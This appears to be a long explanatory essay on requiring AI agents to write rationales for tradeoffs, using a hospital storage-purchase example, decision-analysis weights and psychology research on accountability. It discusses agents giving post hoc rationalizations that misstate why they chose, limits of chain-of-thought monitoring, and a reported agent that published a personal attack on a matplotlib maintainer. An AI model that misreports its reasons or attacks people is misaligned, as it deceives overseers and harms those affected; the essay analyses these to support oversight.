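# Written rationales as a way to hold AI agents to account for tradeoffs

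## What a written rationale is meant to do

A written rationale is a short text in which whoever made a choice explains the reasons for it to someone who can question, approve or reject it. Judges, civil servants and purchasing officers have long had to write them. Some lawyers and computer scientists now want the same from AI agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that take actions towards a goal rather than just answering questions. When an agent has to give up some of one aim to get more of another, it would have to write down why, so that somebody can check.

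Suppose a hospital group lets an agent buy its backup storage, and two suppliers qualify. Alder charges $41,000 a year and had its last security audit three years ago. Birch charges $52,000 a year and passed an audit this spring. The agent signs with Alder. When its operator, the organisation that runs it, asks why, the agent replies that both suppliers meet the hospital's minimum security standard and that Alder saves $11,000 a year.

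The criteria here are cost and security, the aims on which the agent compared its options. A criterion's weight is how much it counts in the choice relative to the others. The agent's reply is the rationale, and the operator who reads it is the reviewer, though another model could also do that job. The reply sounds reasonable but may be wrong about why the agent chose Alder. The agent may have chosen it only because it came first in the list of offers. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale names the factors that actually moved the choice. Post hoc rationalization is giving reasons found after the choice as though they had produced it. It is hard to detect because the reasons can be good ones, as saving $11,000 is here even if it had no effect on the decision.

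In an early call for agents that can explain their decisions, *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) observed that people can usually say which options they considered, why they preferred one, and even how they might have decided in other circumstances. Langley argued that agents should do the same on request, and that a plausible post hoc rationalization would not count. An agent must therefore store the alternatives and its reasons while it is deciding, then retrieve them when someone asks. Langley concluded that opaque policies learned from large training sets could not meet this standard. That rules out language models, and so most of the agents people now want to question. Asking these agents for rationales means asking for an account without the transparent decision process that Langley thought it needed.

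### Log, chain of thought, rationale

The storage purchase produces several kinds of text that are easy to confuse. The log records that the agent opened two offers, looked up a price, and sent an order. The chain of thought is the reasoning the model wrote before it answered. The rationale is what the agent wrote for the reviewer.

Records of an agent's actions and its written rationales often end up in the same file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, along with reasoning traces that include the plans an agent rejected. Keeping these together makes sense for an investigator, but they are different kinds of evidence. The surrounding software can record that an order went out regardless of what the model writes, while a rejected plan appears only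 as the model described it.

A written rationale is meant to explain why an agent made a tradeoff by choosing one option over others, which even a good list of steps doesn't do. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants watched an agent work through a task with an explanation beside each step. They liked this and found the work easier to verify, but one participant pointed out that the agent had several options at one step and never explained why it took the one it did.

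A rationale is easy to confuse with a chain of thought, since both are prose about reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks what a reviewer might see by its distance from the model's computation. Internal activations are closest, followed by the raw reasoning trace, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and finally the explanation shown to a user, which is where a rationale belongs. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortion. A summary may drop the hedging and backtracking that would have shown how unsure the model was, and a user-facing explanation may favour clarity, policy compliance or persuasion over fidelity. The paper's experiments cover only activations and raw traces, so its warning about summaries and explanations is untested there. The warning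 is still plausible for rationales, because they are the only one of these texts meant to satisfy a reader.

### What accountability requires

Writers on AI mostly take their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted to establish whether European Union institutions were accountable at all, so he needed a narrow definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

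Publishing information is not enough to hold an agent to account, because transparency does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it. There must also be a possibility of sanctions, even if no one ever imposes them, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because it also covers bad publicity, rewards, and a forum's power to block or amend a decision.

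The explaining stage is easy for an agent, and the hospital's purchasing software could enforce it by refusing any order that arrives without a rationale. But the rationale has no forum unless someone reads it.

Three participants in the spreadsheet study wanted to ask the agent follow-up questions, because fixed explanations did not tell them enough. An agent built on a language model can take such questions in plain English. But if the question comes a week later, the agent has only the records its operator kept from the original run, and its answer may be a new interpretation of them. Kun (2025) complained in *Can AI be Accountable?* that too much of today's AI cannot be questioned, drawn into discussion or sanctioned. Agents that converse have weakened the first two parts of that complaint, at least on the surface, but the part about sanctions still applies.

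At the judging stage, the reviewer can approve the order, send it back or block it. An agent that needs sign-off before it can buy is in much the same situation as the ministers Bovens describes, who must defend their position to a parliamentary committee before they leave for negotiations in Brussels and may have to change it if they fail to convince. But a veto affects only the agent's order, because the agent has no standing or job to lose, as a minister who loses the argument might.

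### Who bears the consequences

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on AI accountability and draws on 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI professionals. It argues that better standards or audits cannot fix some failures of accountability, because AI systems lack what accountability requires. Nobody can sue, fine or imprison them ("We cannot put an algorithm to jail," one engineering manager said), and they have no concept of punishment.

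It is hard to punish a particular AI agent. Punishing the underlying model also punishes every "innocent" instance of it, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out, while punishing one agent's ID leaves its user free to start a new instance under a new ID. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares an agent that copies itself and gets new credentials to a phoenix company, a firm that closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name.

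So the consequences have to fall on people and organisations. In a hierarchy, Bovens writes, the person at the top answers to the outside world and then deals with subordinates internally. The hospital would likewise answer for the storage contract and then decide for itself what to do with the agent. The difficulty is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One company trained the model, another may have packaged it as a purchasing agent, the hospital set the budget and the instructions, and an employee clicked "approve", so each can blame the others.

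Sometimes no one can be found to answer for what an agent did. Nguyen and colleagues describe an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, that offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent used a human-seeming identity on several sites, and for more than a week no one could identify its operator, so observers had plenty of the agent's writing but no one to hold accountable for it.

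In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that law must tie each action of an AI to a human principal, but think this will not be enough because agents make countless decisions that no human reviews. They argue that a competent agent with its own goals would refrain from harm if the legal penalty set those goals back, whether or not it is conscious. The law would need a stable entity to penalise, so they propose a kind of corporation that humans own and AIs run, with assets it can lose. That may one day give agents a stake in the judgement, but AI systems are not currently legal persons, and the hospital's agent has no assets to lose.

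Operators and developers do have things they can do to an agent. They can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or take away its permission to buy. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, list four remedies from work on public services, and these show how far such measures go:

| Remedy | In the storage case | Can retraining or withdrawn permissions supply it? |
|---|---|---|
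| Redress | Cancel the contract and move the data to Birch | No. The operator has to do it |
| Sanction | Make whoever is responsible pay a price | Only in form, unless the prospect changes how the agent chooses |
| Compensation | Pay for losses from a data breach | No. Someone with money must pay |
| Guarantee of non-repetition | Stop the next agent from skimping on security | Partly. Withdrawn permissions stop this agent; retraining makes a repeat less likely |

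Withdrawing a permission is more reliable than retraining because the software then blocks the purchase, but the hospital also loses whatever the agent was useful for. Retraining reaches every copy that uses the new version of the model, but the hospital usually has to ask the developer to do it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that agents could be required to carry registered capital or insurance to compensate for the damage they cause. A person or a firm would still have to provide the money.

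### Three claims that can come apart

People who favour written rationales tend to expect at least three benefits from them, and evidence for one benefit is weak evidence for the others.

One purpose of a written rationale is to make the decider more careful. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to devote more effort to goals it must answer for, to choose plans that follow recognised good practice, and to keep better records. The agent must know that it will have to give reasons before it chooses a supplier. The requirement may also have drawbacks. Cranefield and Oren cite work on human institutions in which people who expected to be called to account paid more attention to extraneous factors and took fewer risks. They think a rational artificial agent should avoid these effects, but a system with human biases built into its design might not. Language models learn from human writing,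 so it would be rash to assume that they avoid them.

A separate claim is that the rationale gives the reviewer information, which it might do even if writing it didn't change the choice. If the agent writes that both suppliers meet the security standard, the hospital can look up the standard and check. The hospital can't as easily check whether security entered into the decision at all, so on that question the rationale's value depends on its faithfulness. Its value also depends on the reviewer. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models some code, another model's reasoning about the code's security flaws, that model's answer and the correct answer. On 59 test cases, the jury's verdicts fully matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always giving the most common label would have scored 53%. In one case, the model being judged blamed an overflow on a mechanism that does not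 exist, and the jury accepted this unanimously. The jury was reviewing raw reasoning traces, not rationales, but a reviewer of rationales can also miss a mistake despite having everything needed to catch it.

The remaining claim is that a dated rationale leaves a record people can return to when something goes wrong, to assign blame or to fix the process. It can do this even if nobody read it at the time and the agent took no extra care. Cranefield and Oren illustrate how a process might be fixed with an invented earthquake, in which a robot delivers supplies hours late after running into a hazard that was not on its map. When questioned, the robot explains that a rule let it request a new aerial survey only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator cuts the limit to one hour and also orders more frequent mapping, which reduces maintenance. A few days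 later, several drones fail. This time the inquiry traces the failures to the operator, who had not consulted a technician.

If the storage contract went wrong, the hospital's file would show what the agent claimed about security and who relied on that claim to approve the purchase. Those facts are useful even if the stated reasons had no influence on the agent's decision. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) go further in *Follow the Norm* and treat even a post hoc rationale as audit evidence about the model.

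### The case from law

The fullest recent argument for requiring AI systems to give reasons is in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how law might guide the design of these systems. Kolt and colleagues argue that giving reasons has two functions. It creates legitimacy, both practically, because others can oversee the decision, and morally, because it respects people as rational and autonomous. It also partly makes up for the public's inability to watch its agents in real time. Law relies on reason-giving wherever someone has wide discretion and specialised knowledge, as administrative agencies, company directors and trustees do. In American administrative law, whether a decision is lawful depends on the reasons the agency gave for it.

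AI agents have discretion, know things their operators do not, and work too fast for anyone to supervise closely. Kolt and colleagues write that monitoring the chain of thought could help, but that such methods are often unreliable and fail to capture the reasons behind an output. They suggest requiring the kind of "legally valid justifications" that society expects from human decision-makers, and their institutional proposals include mandating justifications when an AI system makes high-stakes decisions or takes actions that could violate legal rights. In one of their examples, a user wants an agent to unmask anonymous social media accounts, but its standing instructions contain only the words "respect privacy". The agent would have to justify how it interpreted them. They add that building an AI system to comply with the law does not absolve its developer or user of responsibility.

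The analogy is a good one, but it depends on a forum and a consequence, which an agent's operator may not have. An administrative agency writes its reasons knowing that a court can throw the decision out. A bare instruction to "explain your choice" provides neither. A justification can also be legally valid without being the actual reason for the decision. This may not matter much for legitimacy, since a reviewer can judge whether the stated grounds are good enough to support the decision. It matters a great deal if the rationale is supposed to replace watching the agent at work. An agent that signed with Alder because Alder came first in the list could still submit a valid justification about cost, and the hospital would not know how the agent will choose next time.

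## Why one choice fits many different reasons

Suppose the hospital could be sure that the order of the list had no effect on the agent. It still wouldn't know why the agent chose Alder, because agents with very different priorities would have made the same choice.

Decision analysts usually describe a choice between competing aims with the additive model. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) first circulated the standard textbook on it as *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. The decision-maker scores each option on each criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. The weights add up to 1, so raising one means lowering at least one other. INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, calls this the most common value model for decisions with several objectives.

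Say the hospital scores its two offers out of ten, where higher is always better, and adds a third criterion, the speed at which the supplier restores lost data. Alder (supplier A) scores 8 on cost, 5 on security and 7 on speed. Birch (supplier B) scores 5, 9 and 6. If cost has a weight of 0.5, security 0.3 and speed 0.2, A's total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.9, and B's is 6.4. Here are the totals for that set of weights and two others:

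| Cost weight | Security weight | Speed weight | A's total | B's total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 6.4 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.4 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 7.2 | B |

A leads B by 3 points on cost and 1 point on speed, and trails by 4 points on security. The agent therefore picks A whenever

3 × cost weight + speed weight > 4 × security weight.

The speed weight is whatever the other two leave over, which is 1 − cost weight − security weight. Putting that in and collecting terms gives

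security weight < (1 + 2 × cost weight) / 5.

With a cost weight of 0.5, any security weight below 0.4 leads to A. If every possible set of weights counts equally, about 54% of them lead to A. So a reviewer can infer very little from the choice of A except that security didn't count for too much. "Cost decided it" and "speed decided it" both fit the choice. A reviewer who sees one choice and one rationale can't tell which is true without seeing more choices or rerunning the case with a score changed.

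Both explanations are also vaguer than they look. In the second row of the table, speed has three times the weight of cost, but A's lead on cost is three times its lead on speed. Each adds 0.6 to A's total lead, and B would win if either were removed. An agent that wrote "speed decided it" would describe its priorities correctly but leave out that cost mattered just as much in this purchase.

British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of choosing a family car. If all the cars on offer are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight, even if it seems like the most important criterion, because it does little to separate them. The guidance therefore tells officials to weight the gap between the best and worst option on each criterion, a method called swing weighting. People don't do this naturally.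 In two experiments reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, the weights people gave when asked directly about importance did not reflect how far apart the options were. Someone could therefore sincerely say "Security was our top priority" about a purchase in which security made no difference.

### Learning the weights from many choices

More choices narrow down the possible reasons. Suppose the agent next has to choose between supplier C, which scores 9 on cost, 5 on security and 4 on speed, and supplier D, which scores 5, 5 and 8. They tie on security, and C leads by 4 points on cost but trails by 4 on speed, so the agent picks C only if it gives cost more weight than speed. If it picks C, the share of possible weights that fit its choices so far falls from 54% to 31%, and "speed mattered most" is no longer a possible explanation.

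Market researchers use the same logic to work out what customers want. In *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) use each answer to narrow the set of possible weights toward a single point. They look for questions on which the customer would be almost indifferent, since either answer then removes about half of the remaining weights. Someone reviewing an agent's past purchases likewise learns more from close calls than from purchases in which one supplier was better on everything, since those rule out none of the possible weights.

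A single answer that goes against the customer's real preferences can ruin this method. The cut then removes the true weights, and later answers can only lead to a point on the wrong side of it. To fix this, Toubia and colleagues treat the weights that an answer contradicts as less likely, without ruling them out.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, also allows for slips by assuming that the agent will probably, but not certainly, pick the option with the higher total. Let L be A's lead over B, which is the sum of each weight times the difference in scores. The chance of choosing A is then 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), so a lead of 0 gives even odds and a lead of 3 gives about a 95% chance. The analyst looks for the weights that make the agent's recorded choices most likely. These weights needn't add up to 1, because their overall size reflects how consistently the agent follows the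 totals.

The ratios between the weights are more useful to the hospital. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value tradeoff as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. If the weights are 0.5 for cost and 0.3 for security, a gain of 0.6 points on cost (0.3 ÷ 0.5) makes up for a loss of one point on security. If the analyst enters cost in dollars, the same ratio gives the price the agent will pay for an extra point of security, and a hospital manager can judge whether that price is reasonable.

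Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used logistic regression to estimate preference weights that they had trained into language models. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had five randomly drawn weights, which never appeared in the training data. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers estimated the weights from those choices. The estimates correlated with the original weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the shortfall may come from the models' training and some from the estimation. The researchers wanted the estimates so that they could check the weights the models reported.

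A hospital's purchasing records would be harder to analyse than randomly generated choices. If the cheapest supplier always comes first in the list, no regression can separate the effect of price from the effect of position. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) avoids this problem by using a mock shop. According to Columbia Business School, the shop displayed eight products in a grid, and the researchers shuffled their positions and varied their prices, ratings, review counts and badges over thousands of sessions. Models differed sharply in how strongly they responded to price, ratings and reviews, and a product's position on the page also affected their choices. The MIT Media Lab has run similar tests on 17 agents, in more than 80,000 experiments.

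Weights estimated for one model may therefore be wrong for another, and a hospital that switches models would have to estimate them again. The analyst also has to include influences that an agent is unlikely to mention in a rationale, such as position. Even then, the weights only summarise how the agent chooses and don't show that it multiplies and adds anything internally.

### Hard limits

In the additive model, a large enough gain on one criterion can make up for almost any loss on another. Suppose supplier E joins A and B and scores 10 on cost, 3 on security and 10 on speed. Under the first set of weights, E's total is 7.9 and it wins easily. But the hospital may have a rule that patient data must never go to a supplier that scores below 4 on security. Under the British guidance, officials apply such thresholds before they start weighing. They rate the options red, amber or green and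 drop the red ones.

If an agent follows the hospital's rule and then picks A for its price, no set of weights on these scores can reproduce its choice. An average of 40% B and 60% E scores 8 on cost, 5.4 on security and 8.4 on speed. That equals A on cost and beats it on the other two, so whatever the weights are, either B or E must have a higher total than A. An analyst could still fit weights to a series of such choices, but could easily mistake a rule about bad suppliers for a general concern with security.

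Changing how facts turn into scores can save the model. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, give the example of someone who prefers three pairs of pants to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of pants. Scores with diminishing returns can explain both preferences, unlike a simple count of garments, because they make the fourth pair of pants worth less than the first. Similarly, the hospital could give any supplier below the security threshold a score of minus 100. The agent would then avoid E, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the table whether minus 100 stood for a legal prohibition or a strong dislike.

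This repair doesn't work when the value of one criterion depends on another. Fast recovery is little use if an intruder has corrupted the backups, so no fixed score for speed is right at every level of security. The British guidance calls for independent criteria and suggests that officials watch for experts who answer "it depends" when asked for a score.

### Values without a common scale

Some choices are hard even when nobody has broken a rule and all the facts are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. The additive model can't represent them, because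 any two totals are either equal or one is higher.

In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Other philosophers reply that one option is better but we don't know which, or that "better" is a vague word with borderline cases, like "bald". A reviewer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on any of these views a precise table of weights makes the choice look more clear-cut than it is.

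In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) starts from the idea that a choice is hard when several permissible ways of weighting the aims disagree. Wang suggests, without testing it, that an agent could carry several sets of weights and treat a choice as hard when they favour different options. The hospital might well find both the first and third rows of the table reasonable, though one favours A and the other B. If Alder cut its price and its cost score rose to 8.5, A's totals would be 7.15 and 6.45. B's would still be 6.4 and 7.2, so the disagreement would remain, as it does after the small improvement to the legal career.

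Someone's choice doesn't show whether they found it hard to make. In Wang's example, a traveller who books Lisbon over Barcelona may simply prefer Lisbon, may have found neither city better and picked one arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer Lisbon only after thinking it over. Wang's main argument concerns systems built to maximise a total, and he accepts that it may not apply directly to language models, which can write that a choice is hard. He adds that no study has shown that these models can distinguish a hard choice from a tie or from ordinary uncertainty.

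### What a rationale can add

With a hard limit, the agent can write that it rejected E because of the hospital's rule on security scores. The reviewer can then check whether the rule exists, who made it, and whether E scores 3.

When a choice is hard, the agent can write that reasonable weights favored different options and say what it did next, such as asking a person or picking at random. A hospital may accept a random pick between two brands of printer paper but still want to decide for itself how much security to give up for $11,000. If the agent used a single set of weights, the hospital wouldn't see that there was a decision to make, because whoever chose the weights had already made it. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which each candidate formula ranked all the patients automatically. The researchers compared how the formulas affected deaths and regional fairness, and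 let policymakers choose between them. Even if the agent's account of a hard choice is a post hoc rationalization, the reviewer at least knows to try other weights.

A written reason can also make later choices more consistent. Suppose neither supplier is better and the agent signs with A. The next year it moves to a slightly worse offer from B, and the year after that to an offer from A that is worse than the original. Each move is defensible, since neither offer was clearly better at the time, but the hospital ends up with a worse version of the contract it started with. Philosophers have long worried about such sequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, John Broome argues that people may change their minds as long as they disown the earlier choice. Chang thinks that a person who commits to one of two options that are on a par creates a new reason to stick with it.

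An agent may well be unable to commit itself in this way, and Wang argues that no known technology lets AI agents revise their own aims as people do. The hospital can make the commitment instead, by taking the agent's stated reason for choosing A and making that reason its policy for the next contract. To switch to B later, the agent has to explain why the reason no longer holds.

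## What having to justify a choice does to people

A stated reason may help the hospital with next year's contract, but people who favour written rationales also hope that having to give one will improve the choice itself. Psychologists have tested this on people for about five decades. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2019) reviewed 266 experiments and found that accountability had many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave.

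An older and better-known review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), concluded more cautiously that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Accountability helps most when people learn of it before they form an opinion, don't know what their audience thinks, and expect questions about how they reached the decision. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock later told *Government Executive* (2017), a magazine for American federal managers, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

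A rule for AI agents could easily fail to meet these conditions. For example, it might let the hospital's agent place its order first and then explain it to a manager who has complained about costs all year, and whose views the agent may well know.

### Before and after taking a stand

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment with 325 people that tested both timing and audience. Participants gave their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. The researchers promised some of them anonymity and told the rest that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of this second group knew nothing about the other person's views, while others were told the person was liberal or conservative. Some participants wrote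 down their thoughts on each issue before marking their opinion on a scale, and others wrote them down afterwards.

Two coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who simply called capital punishment barbaric scored 1, and someone who thought some crimes deserved it but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. These were the averages:

| Who would hear the justification | Thoughts written before taking a stand | Thoughts written after taking a stand |
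|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Having to justify their views to someone whose opinions they didn't know made people's thinking more complex, but only if they wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position. Those who wrote afterwards mostly collected reasons why they were right, which the researchers call defensive bolstering, and their thoughts were simpler than those of anonymous participants, who answered to nobody. Commitment alone didn't cause this, since the anonymous participants' thoughts were about equally complex whether they wrote before or after committing.

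Advance warning didn't prevent one-sided writing either. All the accountable participants knew before they gave their opinions that they would have to justify them. The groups differed only in when they wrote, and those who wrote after taking a stand gave one-sided accounts. They may still have thought carefully beforehand, but nobody recorded their thoughts at that point. If the hospital warns its agent to expect questions but collects the rationale after the order, it repeats that group's conditions.

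Accountability can also make people stick to a bad decision. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw on decision-makers whose policy was failing. Those with little job security and a sceptical board to answer to were the most likely to put more resources into the policy.

People who knew their audience's politics shifted their opinions towards the audience's. On a seven-point scale on which higher scores are more liberal, the average opinion was 4.80 among anonymous participants, 5.49 among those expecting a liberal and 4.37 among those expecting a conservative. The shift happened only among people who wrote their thoughts first, which suggests that they persuaded themselves of the other person's view while preparing for the conversation. The researchers had thought that the shift might instead be quick and almost automatic. Someone can therefore write a rationale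 in good faith, before deciding, and still reach the decision the reader wanted.

Something similar happened with professionals in *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999), where staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

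### More thought, worse predictions

Complex thinking often helps, though it isn't necessarily correct. In Tetlock's earlier experiments, people who expected to justify their judgments relied less on their first impression of the evidence in a legal case and had more realistic confidence in their predictions about others. In Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, professional regulators and students worked on a task with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved their recall and kept them from giving too much weight to what they had read last.

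The same habit of considering everything can do harm when much of the information is useless. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also learned irrelevant facts, for example that he played tennis a few times a month or had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Such facts tend to pull predictions towards the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect.

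Participants who were not accountable to anyone predicted a grade average about 0.58 points from the university's norm when they knew only the hours, and 0.32 points from it when they also had the irrelevant facts. Among participants who expected a taped interview about their impressions, adding the irrelevant facts reduced the distance from 0.62 to 0.11. A second task, judging whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser, gave the same pattern.

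When the extra facts were relevant and supported the same prediction as the hours, the accountable participants made bolder predictions than the others did, so caution alone doesn't explain their behavior. They used more of the information they received but were no better at telling which of it mattered. Their notes show that some of them worked hard to find meaning in trivia. One participant took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and so of poor grades.

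### Judging the method or the result

A reviewer can hold someone to account for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). A written rationale helps with process accountability, which for a long time most researchers thought was the better kind.

In three studies reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when the right answer was a weighted sum of the cues, as in the additive model, but not when the cues interacted. The cues in the hospital's purchase interact if fast recovery is worthless without good security.

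That comparison leaves open whether process accountability is better than none. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) had 144 people estimate how poisonous invented bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. Over 250 training rounds, one group had to justify 20 randomly chosen estimates so that another person could reproduce them, and justifications that worked earned a chance of a €50 voucher. The cues' effects on how poisonous a bug was interacted in this experiment but added up in a second one with 110 people, where justification should therefore have helped.

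Having to justify their estimates didn't change people's accuracy in either experiment, or how they made the estimates. It only made them slightly less confident right after justifying one. People who gave more informative justifications didn't make better estimates either, which is a problem for a reviewer who hopes to recognise good judgment by the reasons given. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability may have looked good by comparison in earlier studies because outcome accountability made people worse. They also concede that 20 justifications may have been too few to change anyone's habits.

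The largest test, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), lasted ten months and assigned 1,850 people to different rules in a forecasting tournament. Questions included whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The process group earned points for well-reasoned written justifications and for diligence, the outcome group for accuracy, and a hybrid group for both. The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored them from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33.

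Forecasters who were not held accountable did worst, at 0.41. This suggests that even process accountability is better than none, but these forecasters had joined by a different route and received no training, so the comparison is weaker. The process group's written justifications, however, were more useful to other forecasters, who improved their own predictions after reading them, so having to give reasons helped the readers more than the writers.

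Both process and outcome accountability can fail in an organisation. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, warn that process accountability can turn into a ritual for deflecting awkward questions. People can also game outcomes. The food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so the managers shifted the timing of shipments to produce the rise. For backup storage, outcomes also come too late to be much use, and if nobody ever attacks Alder, the hospital won't find out whether its security was good enough.

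### Managers and their scorecards

Most of these experiments asked for opinions or predictions. The closest test of a tradeoff comes from accounting research. Companies use a "balanced scorecard" to judge a division on finances, customers, internal processes and staff together. In 2000, Lipe and Salterio found that managers comparing two divisions relied on the measures common to both and neglected those unique to each division's strategy.

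This could happen with the two storage suppliers. Both state a price, so a buyer can easily compare their prices. If only Birch reports how it screens its staff, the buyer may ignore the screening, however much it matters for security.

Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004), in *The balanced scorecard*, tried two remedies for managers' neglect of unique measures. They required some managers to justify their evaluations to a superior, and gave some an independent report vouching for the quality of the measures. Either remedy increased the use of unique measures. This is good evidence that requiring people to give reasons can lead them to consider a criterion they would otherwise neglect.

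The study doesn't show that the evaluations became more accurate. In *Balanced Scorecard a vliv auditu interních výkazů na důvěru manažerů*, a critique of the study, Šoljaková (2009) reports that the scorecard had 16 measures, half common and half unique, and that the managers saw how far each division had met its targets. She objects that meeting a target is weak evidence that the measure itself is useful. The managers may also have guessed that their superior would want them to use the unique measures, since the company had gone to the trouble of designing them. If so, they were partly conforming to an audience whose views they thought they knew.

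The original bias isn't universal either. Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, found both kinds of measure informative. Other evidence suggests that justification can have the opposite effect. Weiler (2020), in *Mitigating Common Measures Bias*, cites a product-choice study by Markman and Medin in which people's justifications favoured the features that were easiest to compare.

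Weiler's own experiments suggest that people can report giving a factor more weight without it affecting their judgment. Participants rated two divisions, some after a three-minute lesson on why every measure matters. Those who had the lesson reported giving more weight to the non-financial measures, but only the weight they put on financial measures explained how their ratings changed. A longer, hands-on lesson in a second experiment also changed the reported weights, but participants still relied more on the financial measures. So if the hospital required every rationale to discuss security, it could get that discussion each time without any change in what it buys.

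### Options that are easy to defend

Having to justify a choice can lead people to favour the option that is easiest to justify. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson studied two ways an extra product changes people's choice between the others. In the attraction effect, adding a product that is clearly worse than another makes people more likely to choose the better one. In the compromise effect, people become more likely to choose a product when the addition puts it in the middle of the range. Both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others.

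Suppose a third supplier offers the hospital storage for $45,000 a year and was last audited four years ago. It costs more than Alder and its audit is older, so nobody should choose it. In the additive model, it can't affect the choice between Alder and Birch, because their totals stay the same. But the buyer can now argue that Alder beats a rival on both price and audit date. Similarly, a buyer who picks the middle of three offers can answer both critics who wanted to spend less and critics who wanted better security.

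Later work found limits to the attraction effect. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reproduced it when products appeared as rows of numbers, but it mostly vanished when people saw pictures or tried the products. Procurement decisions mostly rely on rows of numbers, the format in which the effect did appear.

### Reasons found afterwards

People can also choose something because of its position, like an agent that picks Alder because it came first in the list. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all of them denied it when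 the researchers suggested it.

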